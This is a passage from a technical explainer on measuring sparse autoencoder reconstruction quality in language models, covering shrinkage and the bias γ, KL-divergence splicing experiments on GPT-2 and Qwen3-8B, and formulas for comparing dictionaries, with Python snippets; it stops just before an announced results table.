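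The gated dictionaries also had higher loss recovered at the same L0. To find out how much of that advantage came from correcting the lengths, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took standard autoencoders trained on GELU-1L, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This brought γ to about 1 but closed only a small part of the gap, so the standard autoencoders had also learned worse directions.

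The formula for γ suggests why a repair to length is worth so little. Multiplying every reconstruction by 1/γ lowers the mean squared error by

$$A\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)^2$$

At γ = 0.9, rescaling the reconstruction by the best single factor reduces the mean squared error by about 1.2% of A. If A is 0.66 of the mean squared norm of the activations and the dictionary leaves 20% of that norm unexplained, this rescaling reduces the 20% to about 19%. Rescaling each feature by its own factor can reduce the error somewhat more, because it can also change the direction of the reconstruction.

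Reconstructions could point in worse directions because the dictionary is worse or because the encoder selects features poorly from a good dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by discarding the encoders and using a slower search algorithm, gradient pursuit, to pick features and strengths for each activation. The gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. Much of the standard autoencoder's deficit therefore seems to come from its encoder.

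*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) gives two hypotheses for why ReLU and TopK dictionaries differ on the SAEBench tests. One is shrinkage, and the other is that ReLU dictionaries reconstruct less accurately overall. The frozen-directions experiment favours the second, or at least suggests that shrinkage in length is a minor part of the explanation.

### How the decoder bias hides shrinkage

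The sparsity penalty applies to feature strengths but not to the decoder bias. If the bias supplies most of a reconstruction's length, the feature strengths can shrink a lot without changing the total length much.

Suppose the bias has length 10 and the rest of the activation, the signal, has length 3 and is perpendicular to the bias. The features reconstruct the signal's direction exactly but only 80% of its length, which is 2.4. The activation has length √109 ≈ 10.44 and the reconstruction has length √105.76 ≈ 10.28.

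| | Measured from zero | Measured from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio r | 0.985 | 0.800 |
| Cosine c | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Relative error ρ | 0.057 | 0.200 |
| γ | 0.987 | 0.800 |

All four numbers look excellent when measured from zero. γ is as vulnerable as r, because the bias adds 100 to both A and B. The difference B − A is 1.44 from either origin, but that is 1.44 out of 107.2 when measured from zero and 1.44 out of 7.2 when measured from the bias.

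Layer 6 in Wright and Sharkey's experiment may be a real example. Its norm ratio was 0.995 before the repair, which suggests almost no shrinkage, yet the repair cut its squared error by 12%, as much as at any other layer. A large shared component would explain both numbers. Longer activations would explain the ratio, because the penalty subtracts a constant amount whatever their length, but they wouldn't explain the drop in error.

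The remedy is to subtract a fixed vector from both x and x̂ before computing γ. The mean of ordinary tokens is still the safer choice for comparing dictionaries, but b_dec is reasonable for this one diagnosis because the penalty acts only on what the features add to b_dec. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes b_dec as a learned mean of the data. Where that is accurate, subtracting either vector should give similar results.

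Rajamanoharan and colleagues define γ on uncentred vectors, which may mask some shrinkage. They still found shrinkage in standard autoencoders, so the features probably shrank more than their plots show.

### When γ is 1 but the lengths are wrong

γ is a weighted average of the single-token values r/c, where the weight of each token is its dot product x̂·x. Long activations have large dot products and dominate the average, as they dominate MSE.

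Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 10 and one has an activation of length 100, and every reconstruction points in exactly the right direction. If the 99 shorter activations have reconstructions that are 20% too short and the long one has a reconstruction that is 14% too long, γ is 1. The dictionary therefore passes the test even though 99% of its reconstructions are too short. This matters in practice because the over-long reconstructions reported for Qwen3-8B also occurred on the activations with the largest norms.

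Computing γ separately for groups of tokens whose activations have similar lengths can produce a false alarm. Suppose half the activations have length 9 and half have length 11, all in the same direction, and the encoder cannot tell them apart. The output with the least squared error then has length 10 for every token. This gives γ = 1.11 for the shorter activations and γ = 0.91 for the longer ones, although rescaling the dictionary's output would not reduce the error. Grouping tokens by the length of their reconstructions avoids the problem, because all these tokens fall into one group, where γ is 1.

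Some spread in the single-token values is therefore normal, but a large spread or a long tail is not. The ratio r/c is awkward to plot because it becomes enormous when c is close to zero and turns negative when c does. The difference r − c is better behaved. It is negative when the reconstruction is too short for its direction and positive when it is too long, and its square is the scale error. Continuing the earlier code, with `d` and `dh` holding the centred activations and reconstructions:

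```python
def gamma(xhat, x):
    return (xhat * xhat).sum() / (xhat * x).sum()

print(gamma(xh[keep], x[keep]))    # measured from zero
print(gamma(dh[keep], d[keep]))    # measured from the mean

gap = dh.norm(dim=-1) / nd - c_mu  # below 0: too short, above 0: too long
q   = torch.tensor([0.05, 0.5, 0.95], device=gap.device)
print(torch.quantile(gap[keep], q))
```

A median well below zero indicates widespread shrinkage, whatever the value of γ. If the median is near zero and the 95th percentile is large, the dictionary overshoots on a minority of tokens. Sorting the tokens by `gap` shows which ones.

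### Dictionaries without an L1 penalty

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries limit the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. With a penalty of λ per active feature, the autoencoder minimizes the loss for a feature with true value g by either returning g exactly, which adds λ to the loss, or returning 0, which adds a squared error of g². A feature that fires therefore keeps its full strength. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows more generally that the ReLU encoder corresponds to an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to penalties on the number of active features.

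The scaling argument gives the same result for a whole dictionary. Multiplying a TopK encoder's weights and biases by s doesn't change which K features are largest, and the loss has no penalty that scaling could reduce. At the end of training, B − A must therefore be zero and γ equal to 1. The same is true for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and for JumpReLU if the thresholds are scaled too.

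The available measurements agree with this. O'Neill and colleagues computed γ for JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries and their own, which they trained on medical text. All had γ close to 1, but their own dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more variance on medical text and had higher cosine similarity. γ only detects whether reconstructions are systematically too short or too long, so it can't show which of two unbiased dictionaries is better.

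Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested shrinkage more directly in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. He trained L1 and TopK autoencoders with about four active features per input, then refitted the feature strengths without changing which features were active. Refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's strengths by 22.5%, so the original strengths were about 82% of the refitted values. The TopK autoencoder's strengths changed by −0.05%. Refitting also recovered 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap, far more than rescaling achieved on GELU-1L. The GELU-1L result is the better guide to language models, because the toy model has only 22 well-represented features, which gives an encoder far fewer chances to select the wrong ones.

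Many researchers now choose these architectures partly to avoid shrinkage. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies reasoning models, uses TopK for this reason. The case that BatchTopK avoids shrinkage relies mostly on the scaling argument. However, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, BatchTopK estimates a fixed threshold for use after training. On text unlike the training data, more or fewer features may exceed that threshold than the budget allowed, and γ may then differ from 1.

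An architecture's name does not guarantee that a model was trained without a penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, adds two sparsity regularisers to TopK autoencoders for vision models, both applied to the activations before the K largest are selected. By the scaling argument, any penalty that falls when all strengths shrink together will push γ below 1, so an evaluator needs to know the full loss or measure γ.

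*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* keeps an L1 penalty but lowers its weight for features that are strongly active on average, which should remove most of the shrinkage in those features. The paper claims that this eliminates the bias, but γ should still be slightly below 1 at the optimum, because the L1 weights have a lower limit and the loss also includes a penalty on squared feature strengths with a constant weight. The paper acknowledges that this kind of squared penalty increases shrinkage in classical regression.

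If a dictionary was trained with no penalty on strengths, a γ far from 1 on the training distribution suggests some other fault, such as stopping training too early or giving the encoder activations in the wrong units during evaluation. If γ is 1 on the training text but 0.9 on new text, the dictionary's strengths don't transfer to the new text.

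## Testing whether direction or size matters to the model

The norm ratio r and the bias γ show whether a reconstruction is too short, and the cosine c shows how much its direction differs from the activation's. None of them measures how much the error harms the model. To test that, an evaluator can replace the activation with several altered vectors, each wrong in a different way, and compare how much the model's predictions change.

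### Five substitutions

Suppose a dictionary returns x̂ with c = 0.9 and r = 0.9, which gives ρ = 0.436. The table lists five vectors that could replace x and the scores each would get.

| Vector spliced in | c | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction x̂ | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.436 |
| x, shortened to the length of x̂ | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| x̂, stretched to the length of x | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.447 |
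| x plus random noise as long as the error | 0.917 | 1.091 | 0.436 |
| A random vector with the cosine and length of x̂ | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.436 |

Continuing the earlier code:

```python
unit = lambda z: z / z.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
col  = lambda s: s[:, None]

e = unit(x)
u = unit(torch.randn_like(x))
v = unit(u - col((u * e).sum(-1)) * e)    # random, at right angles to x
side = (1 - c**2).clamp(min=0).sqrt()

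subs = {
    "reconstruction":  xh,
    "length only":     e * col(nh),
    "length restored": unit(xh) * col(nx),
    "same distance":   x + u * col(rho * nx),
    "same cosine":     (e * col(c) + v * col(side)) * col(nh),
}
```

The evaluator splices in each vector in turn and averages the KL divergence from the unmodified model over the same tokens. The KL for the shortened x measures the effect of the size error alone. If stretching x̂ to the length of x lowers its KL, the dictionary's length errors were making the model's predictions worse, and rescaling could correct them.

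The strictest control is a random vector with the same cosine and length as x̂. Since c and r determine ρ, it also has the same relative error, and it differs from x̂ only in the direction in which it is turned away from x. If x̂ does more damage than this vector, none of the three measures can reflect the difference.

Adding random noise of the same length as the error is simpler and more common, but it changes the direction of x slightly less than the reconstruction does. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to x, so the noise lengthens the vector by a factor of √(1 + ρ²). At a cosine of 0.9, the noise turns the vector by 23.6 degrees, while x̂ is 25.8 degrees from x. At a cosine of 0.99, the difference is negligible.

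A quick way to check the code is to splice in the shortened x after the last block. In most models, only a final normalisation and the output matrix come between that point and the prediction, so the KL should be zero, up to rounding.

### Gurnee's experiment on GPT-2

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, made this comparison at every layer of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries were Joseph Bloom's, trained on the residual stream with 32 features per dimension, and the text was two million tokens in sequences of 128. The substitutions fell into three groups:

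- The reconstruction and its length-restored version had the highest KL, and restoring the length made it slightly worse.
- Random vectors at the same distance or the same cosine had a much lower KL, though not a trivial one.
- The original activation with only its length changed had a KL of almost zero.

The reconstructions did 2.2 to 4.5 times as much damage as random errors of the same length, depending on the layer. Gurnee recommends reporting the random baseline's KL next to the dictionary's as a standard measure. The result for the shortened activations shows that these dictionaries' size errors were nearly harmless. Restoring the length didn't help, which is expected because the best length for an imperfect direction is r = c.

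The near-zero KL is stronger evidence about the dictionaries than about the model. In the worked example, changing only the length moves the activation by 0.1 of its length, while the full error moves it by 0.436. If damage grew with the square of the distance and direction made no difference, the length-only change would do about a nineteenth as much damage as the full error.

Cosine similarity therefore measures the change in direction, which is the harmful part of the error, but it doesn't measure how harmful a particular change is, if at all. Two vectors at the same angle from x had effects on GPT-2's predictions that differed several-fold.

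Two further tests rule out simple explanations of the gap. One explanation is that errors in neighbouring reconstructions are correlated and so compound when every token is replaced, whereas random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced only token 32 in 16,000 contexts and tracked the KL over the next 16 tokens. The KL fell for all substitutions, but at token 32 and the one after it, the KL for the reconstruction was still more than twice that for the random error, with a single exception at layer 11. The second test showed that the whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards, so a few extreme values did not produce the higher average.

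The gap varied so much between tokens that its layer average of 3 is a poor guide to any one token. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction's KL with the KLs of 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions had a KL near the random average, and many had a far higher one. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, and how rare a token was made no difference.

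Gurnee also states in the summary that shrinkage does not cause the gap. One commenter, who had proposed a fine-tuning repair for shrinkage, objected that correcting the overall length is not the same as correcting each feature. The objection is fair because an L1 penalty also changes the reconstruction's direction, which rescaling can't correct. The experiment rules out uniform shortening as the cause, but not uneven shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's repair removed about a quarter of the added perplexity, which suggests that uneven shrinkage explains some of the damage but not most of it.

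Gurnee prefers KL divergence to loss recovered because it also measures changes in the probabilities of tokens other than the correct one. A commenter doubted that all these changes are worth explaining, since some may be noise. The reply was that KL weights each change by the probability the original model gave that token, so changes to unlikely tokens count for little.

### Whether random noise is a fair comparison

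The most serious objection is one that Gurnee raised first and several commenters repeated: the model may ignore most random directions. For a small error δ = x̂ − x at one token,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where F is an n × n matrix, the Fisher information, that records how sensitive the model's prediction is to a movement of the activation in each direction. Cosine similarity treats all directions at right angles to x alike, and F doesn't. An error in an insensitive direction costs nothing at any cosine for which the approximation holds.

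Gurnee gave the example of a space with 1,000 dimensions, in which activations occupy 500 and the rest have little effect on the model's output. About half the squared length of random noise falls in the dimensions that have little effect, so an error of the same length lying entirely within the 500 would do about twice the damage. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 2.2 would arise if about 45% of the dimensions affected the output, and a ratio of 4.5 if about 22% did. Neither figure is absurd, so a comparison with random noise alone can't establish that the dictionaries have a special fault.

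Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the test with more realistic noise. They took the difference between two activations from unrelated tokens, scaled it to the length of the dictionary's error and added it to x. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two of them is too, and subtracting removes the part that all activations share. They also tried the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

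Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's gap against ordinary random noise. Against the realistic noise, the gap mostly closed. At layer 6, which they studied most closely, dictionaries at nearly all sparsity levels did about the same damage as the noise, but the match varied considerably from layer to layer, and they did not explain why. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim claim only that the errors are no longer pathologically large, and their layer-by-layer results support this more cautious claim.

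The choice of noise affects the comparison. An earlier experiment moved each activation x towards another activation x′, along x′ − x, which adds part of x′ and removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions of this kind change the output more than directions that leave x in place, so using them as the noise would make a dictionary look better than it is.

When the reconstruction x̂ has the length that minimises its error, the error vector x̂ − x has a cosine of −√(1 − c²) with the activation x, where c is the cosine between x̂ and x. At c = 0.9, this is −0.44. The same holds for centred vectors. The error therefore partly subtracts the token's own content. Noise built from two unrelated activations does not, so a dictionary whose error does slightly more damage than this noise has not necessarily failed.

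In code, the realistic version is a small addition:

```python
pool = x_fit.float()
pool = pool[torch.randperm(len(pool))]
w = unit(pool[:len(x)] - pool[len(x):2 * len(x)])
subs["realistic noise"] = x + w * col(rho * nx)
```

`x_fit` holds ordinary tokens from separate text, as before, and needs at least twice as many rows as `x`. Leaving out the very long activations is important if the noise comes from a covariance matrix, because they would put almost all of the GPT-2 noise along the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found. Lee and Heimersheim's two kinds of noise gave nearly the same KL, which suggests that this problem didn't affect their results, but using differences between real activations as the noise is safer.

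One commenter on Gurnee's post instead took the finding as tentative evidence for the dictionaries. On this view, later layers use an activation's dot products with particular directions and treat small values as zero. Random noise spreads thinly over all these directions and falls below the threshold, while a small mistake in a true feature's strength is concentrated in one direction and exceeds it. A reply pointed out that, if so, reconstructions should always be far into the tail of the random distribution, and many are not.

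Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature that was inactive in the passage. Every dictionary's feature directions changed the output more than ordinary random directions did, as the commenter's account predicts. But the model was also sensitive to realistic noise, which follows the directions in which real activations differ. Some dictionaries' features had more effect than this noise and some had less, and the sparser dictionaries' features had the most.

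Replications outside the residual stream gave mixed results. On dictionaries for attention outputs in GPT-2, Gurnee found a ratio of 0.9 to 1.7, and a larger share of the damage came from the change in length. Another commenter compared reconstructions with random vectors of the same cosine, using attention and MLP outputs at the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. At GPT-2's first attention output, the random vector did far more damage than the reconstruction, with a KL of apparently about 2.6 compared with 0.46. The cosine there was low, and the commenter suggested that reconstructions may do less damage than random vectors at low cosines but more at high ones. Nobody in the discussion tested that systematically.

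Engels and colleagues found another reason to doubt that random noise is a good model of dictionary error. Working with released dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector. The map predicted about half of the error, which would be impossible if the error were random. Little of this comes from the map undoing shrinkage. They then replaced the activations with reconstructions that contained either the linearly predictable part of the error or the remainder, and each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. This is some support for relative error as a measure, because within one dictionary the two kinds of error seem to raise the loss by about the same amount per unit of length. However, one of them looks much harder for a larger dictionary to remove.

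### Large errors that cost little

A reconstruction can also have a large error and do little harm to the model's predictions. An end-to-end autoencoder trains on the KL divergence of the spliced model instead of the distance from x. Lee and Heimersheim note that such dictionaries generally have a high squared error and a low KL. When they stretched the error vectors of these dictionaries at layer 6, the KL stayed low until the vector was about 50 units long and then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82, so the reconstructions can be more than half that distance from the activation before the prediction suffers much. These dictionaries would score worse on cosine similarity or relative error than an ordinary dictionary that harms the model more.

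For ordinary errors, the KL curves also typically began with a plateau, though a less pronounced one, and then climbed steadily. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) looked for such plateaus around reconstructions by moving activations towards a target and recording where the model's output changed fastest. Reconstructions had plateaus much like those around real activations, with a small systematic shift in where the change came. The model treats a reconstruction mostly as it would a real activation, so the mismatch between them is hard to notice from its response to small perturbations.

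Because of plateaus, relative error does not reliably predict damage. Halving a relative error ρ that is already on the plateau barely reduces the KL divergence, while halving one beyond the plateau may remove most of it.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* appears to offer a larger example. With eight active features per token, explained variance rises from 0.81 on Pythia-70M to 0.96 on Pythia-410M, while the spliced model's loss gets worse. The evidence is too weak to support the post's claim that cosine similarity and relative error agree with the loss. Each dictionary comes from one training run, and the confidence intervals for the loss overlap across all three models at every sparsity level. The middle model, Pythia-160M, has the highest cosine similarity but the second-best loss score.

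The post's own follow-up is stronger evidence against the claim. All the dictionaries had trained on ten million tokens, which left the wider ones less fully trained. With a hundred million tokens and 32 active features, the larger model's dictionary preserved the loss better, reversing the earlier result. At eight features, five times as much training nearly doubled Pythia-70M's loss score, from 0.34 to 0.67, a much bigger change than the difference between models. It is still true that activations at the middle layer of Pythia-410M have about 18 times the variance of those in Pythia-70M, which is how an explained variance of 0.96 can accompany a relative error of 0.58.

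### Swapping directions and lengths between tokens

Naihin and Stambler also compared direction and size without a dictionary, using 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. In one run they replaced the direction of a token's activation with its partner's and kept its length, and in the other they replaced its length and kept its direction. Exchanging directions changed the output 87 to 2,560 times as much as exchanging lengths, and the ratio grew with depth.

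The ratio depends on how far each change moves x as much as on how sensitive the model is to direction and length. If the two activations have a cosine of 0.5, giving x its partner's direction moves it by its whole length. If their lengths differ by 10%, giving x its partner's length moves it by a tenth of its length. The squared distances differ by a factor of 100, so if KL grows with the square of the distance, a model equally sensitive in every direction would produce a ratio of about 100. If the lengths differed by 2%, the ratio would be about 2,500.

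Real KL curves don't follow the square law over moves that large, so these figures only show how much of the ratio could come from distance alone. Naihin and Stambler don't report how far the swaps moved the activations. The swaps also differ from the errors a working dictionary makes. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.95 turns the activation by 18 degrees, while a swap between tokens with a cosine of 0.5 turns it by 60 degrees.

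Their other test is more informative. They randomized a token's direction while keeping its length, and compared the damage with the damage from scaling its length by factors between 0.5 and 5.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Damage from a random direction ÷ damage from rescaling |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 3.5 |
| 27 | 11.6 |

Replacing the direction of x with a random one moves x by about 1.4 times its length, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the old one. Stretching x fivefold moves it by four times its length. Some of the rescalings therefore moved the activation further than the change of direction did, but they still did less harm on average. The scaling test supports the claim that the model responds more to direction than to size, but by a factor of 2 to 12 instead of hundreds or thousands.

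The paper gives another figure for layer 18, about 10, from exchanging directions and norms. It describes this procedure in nearly the same way as the swap, but the smallest swap ratio at any of the three layers is 87, so the figure of 10 must come from a different procedure. None of these numbers is safe to quote without describing the procedure that produced it.

For a fair comparison, an evaluator can replace the activation x with (1 − ρ)x or (1 + ρ)x. Either replacement moves the activation exactly as far as the dictionary's error does, but changes only its size. Comparing the resulting KL with the KL from the realistic noise shows how sensitive the model is to size and to direction at the same distance.

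### How a size error becomes a direction error

Rescaling an activation changes the direction of the residual stream once later blocks have added to it, and the size of that change depends on how much they add. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0) and the later blocks add (0, 5, 0), so the stream ends as (10, 5, 0). If a dictionary returns (8, 0, 0) and the later blocks add the same vector, the stream ends as (8, 5, 0), which is 5.4 degrees off. A reconstruction with the correct length but turned 11.5 degrees towards the third axis has the same squared error of 4, and it leaves the final stream 10.3 degrees off.

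The table repeats the calculation with other amounts added, assuming that the blocks add the same vector in every case. This assumption holds exactly for the first attention block after a pure size error, but not after a change in direction, because every block then receives a different input.

| Length added by later blocks | Final angle after the size error | Final angle after the direction error |
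|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 11.5° |
| 5 | 5.4° | 10.3° |
| 10 | 6.3° | 8.1° |

The two errors become more alike as the later blocks add more to the stream. If the blocks add much more than the activation's original length, either error is a displacement of length 2 in a long stream. Later additions can turn a short activation further than a long one, so a dictionary that shortens the activation makes it easier to turn.

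This explains the trend with depth. Naihin and Stambler report typical activation lengths in Qwen3-8B of about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27, so most of what the residual stream holds at layer 27 was added after layer 9. Their better explanation, given in a figure caption, is that fewer layers remain in which length can influence direction. Their main text instead attributes the trend to RMSNorm gradually erasing length with depth, but this effect can't accumulate, because each normalisation completely discards the length of its input and leaves the stream unchanged.

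Length matters more directly in the output of an attention or MLP block, which fits Gurnee's finding that changes in length accounted for more of the damage at attention outputs. Models such as OLMo 2, whose blocks read the stream without normalising it first, need to be tested separately because the GPT-2 and Qwen results may not apply to them.

### Weaker evidence that length carries information

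Naihin and Stambler compared how well cosine and dot product predict the damage from removing a feature's direction, and their results also seem to show that length matters in particular places. The table gives the share of features for which cosine predicted the damage better, where 50% would mean no difference.

| Model | Normalisation | Shallow layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 44% | 78% |
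| Pythia-2.8B | LayerNorm | about 100% | 40% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 83–90% | 50–70% |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | 90–100% | 40–47% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that length matters at shallow layers of Qwen3-8B and at deep layers of the three LayerNorm models. But removing a direction moves the activation by exactly the dot product, so the test favours the dot product, as Naihin and Stambler acknowledge. This bias alone may explain a win rate slightly below 50%.

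The result for Qwen3-8B's layer 9 conflicts with two others in the same paper. In another analysis, cosine's overall win rate is 80–87% across the three layers. When the encoder could learn how much to use an activation's length, it learned to use almost none of it at layer 9. The scaling test is better evidence that size matters early in the model, with a low ratio of 2.2 at layer 9.

Naihin and Stambler suggest that in the LayerNorm models, subtracting the mean coordinate lets some information about length into the block, though they have no direct test of this. The suggestion is hard to accept because LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, discards an activation's length. GPT-2 also uses LayerNorm, and Gurnee found that changing the length by the amounts a dictionary does barely harmed the model. Deep LayerNorm layers need a distance-matched test before anyone concludes that length affects their computation.

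Naihin and Stambler measured how well a single dictionary feature could identify positive and negative product reviews. They report that this sentiment task was the only one of eight on which the standard encoder beat their cosine encoder. Their full results compare four encoders, which differ in the power to which they raise the activation's length when scoring features. A power of 0 ignores length, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary dot product.

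| Encoder | Power of the length | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length-restoring | 0 | 0.795 |
| Cosine, separate power for each feature | 0.076 on average | 0.880 |
| Cosine, one shared power | 0.258 | 0.924 |
| Standard | 1 | 0.915 |

The standard encoder beat only the two encoders that used length least, and the encoder with a shared power did slightly better than the standard one. Accuracy rose with the power up to about a quarter and then levelled off, which suggests that some information about length helps on this task. The comparison used one dataset and one training run per encoder, and the encoders differ in other ways. Accuracy also measures what the features contain, not what the model uses. If activations tend to be longer on words that carry sentiment, a classifier can use that length even though the next block normalises it away.

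## Comparing dictionaries with these measures

One dictionary can score better than another without being a better dictionary. It may use more features per token, the test text may suit it better, or the evaluation code may measure lengths from a different origin. A fair comparison keeps these conditions the same and includes several measures, to see whether they rank the dictionaries in the same order.

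### Conditions to match

Both dictionaries have to reconstruct the same activations, taken from the same model, layer and side of the normalisation step. The evaluator also needs to use the same tokens, mask and origin for both.

L0 is harder to match because developers often can't set it exactly. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640 and note that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty can miss their targets. L0 should therefore be measured on the evaluation tokens, not taken from the training settings. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend training dictionaries with each method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many evaluation scores depend strongly on sparsity.

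An evaluator who has results at several values of L0 can interpolate between them. Suppose dictionary A has a median ρ of 0.42 at an L0 of 40 and 0.36 at 80, and dictionary B has 0.38 at 60. B looks better than the sparser version of A and worse than the denser one. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of L0 gives A a median ρ of about 0.385 at 60, so the two dictionaries are nearly equal.

Training time matters too. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens but kept improving slowly after that. A difference between a dictionary trained on ten million tokens and one trained on 500 million may have little to do with their designs. Comparisons should also report width, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from at the same L0.

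### Measures to report

For each dictionary, a useful report gives L0, the medians of c, ρ and r, the share of tokens with ρ above 1, the median centred cosine, FVE, and the KL divergence after splicing. The mean predictor's scores on the same tokens show how much of a high cosine comes for free. Continuing the earlier code, with `xh_a` and `xh_b` holding the two dictionaries' reconstructions:

```python
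def report(x, xh, mu, keep):
    x, xh = x[keep].float(), xh[keep].float()
    cos = lambda a, b: (a * b).sum(-1) / (a.norm(dim=-1) * b.norm(dim=-1))
    err = (x - xh).norm(dim=-1)
    return {
        "c":         cos(x, xh),
        "c_centred": cos(x - mu, xh - mu),
        "r":         xh.norm(dim=-1) / x.norm(dim=-1),
        "rho":       err / x.norm(dim=-1),
        "fve":       1 - (err**2).sum() / ((x - x.mean(0))**2).sum(),
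    }

A = report(x, xh_a, mu, keep)
B = report(x, xh_b, mu, keep)
print((A["rho"] < B["rho"]).float().mean())
```

The last line prints the share of tokens on which dictionary A's reconstruction is closer to the activation. Comparing the dictionaries token by token reveals a small, consistent advantage that variation between tokens would otherwise hide. The evaluator should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole passages rather than individual tokens, because errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated.

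If the measures disagree about which dictionary is better, the disagreement usually points to a cause:

| Disagreement | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A has the better c, B the better ρ | A's reconstructions have the wrong length | r − c for each token |
| A has the better median ρ, B the better FVE | A does badly on a few tokens far from the mean | ρ in groups of tokens sorted by norm |
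| Raw c is equal, centred c is not | Both reproduce the part that all activations share | The mean predictor's scores |
| A has the better ρ, B the better KL | A's errors lie in directions that change the prediction more | KL from realistic noise of the same length |

### What published evaluations compute

Published scores rarely follow the same convention. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues exclude beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from every evaluation because some released dictionaries, including those of Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. Their core measurements use 128-token passages of web text, with 3,200 passages for loss recovered and 32,000 for L0. The code also returns γ and KL divergence.

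Some models add no marker at the start of a text. For these models, a mask that goes by token identity removes nothing at the first position, so any extremely long activation there stays in the average.

Explained variance has the least standard definition. SAEBench and SAELens, an open-source library for training and evaluating dictionaries, have averaged per-token ratios with each token's squared distance from the mean in the denominator. O'Neill and colleagues define explained variance as 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which subtracts the average error before squaring, so a dictionary whose reconstructions are all wrong by the same vector gets a perfect score.

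A four-token test shows which formula a tool applies. Take these activations and reconstructions:

| x | x̂ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |
| (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| (1, −3, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |

The mean activation is (1, 0, 0), and two of the four reconstructions have an error of length 1. The possible scores are:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| FVE, errors and distances summed before dividing | 0.900 |
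| FVE, ratios averaged over tokens | 0.500 |
| Explained variance, average error subtracted first | 0.950 |
| Explained squared length, measured from zero and summed | 0.917 |
| Cosine, raw, averaged over tokens | 0.908 |
| Cosine, centred, averaged over tokens | 0.854 |
| Cosine, raw, pooled | 0.961 |
| Cosine, centred, pooled | 0.953 |

Depending on the formula, the same four reconstructions explain 50% to 95% of the variance. The differences will usually be smaller on real data, but a tool's documentation may not specify which formula it uses, and the code can change between versions. Running these four vectors through the installed version takes a minute and should show which one it uses.

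### Medical dictionaries against Gemma Scope

O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical dictionaries had a 15–20% advantage in explained variance over Gemma Scope's dictionaries at every L0. Their dictionaries also had higher cosine similarity and loss recovered. The researchers trained their dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, whereas Gemma Scope's learned from general text. They plot all three measures against L0, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single sparsity level, but they show the cosine results only as curves.

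The three measures agree, but cosine and FVE are not independent evidence here. Both sets of dictionaries had γ close to 1, so their reconstructions were close to the best overall length. If that also holds token by token, ρ² is nearly 1 − c², and the cosine must rise when the error falls. For example, if FVE rose from 0.70 to 0.85 and every token were reconstructed equally well, the centred cosine would rise from 0.837 to 0.922. If the shared mean supplied half of the activations' squared length, the raw cosine would rise only from 0.922 to 0.962. Loss recovered is a more independent check because it depends on how the model responds.

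Their formula for explained variance probably raises Gemma Scope's score, if anything. A decoder bias learned on general text may be slightly off for medical text, and the formula removes that offset from the score by subtracting the average error.

The test text is a bigger concern. The medical dataset has about 50 million tokens and training used 49 million, so O'Neill and colleagues could have held out very little of it. The results support using a medical dictionary for medical text, but they can't show that the training method is better in general. Testing that would require scoring both sets of dictionaries on both medical and general text, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries would probably score better on general text.

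### Six image dictionaries at the same L0

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more closely matched comparison. It compared an ordinary TopK dictionary with five designs that might arrange features from general to specific. All had about 6,140 features and used 64 active features per input during evaluation. The activations came from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from Gemma-4 E2B as it processed image patches.

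The table gives their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and cosine similarity, averaged over three training runs. Lower FVU is better.

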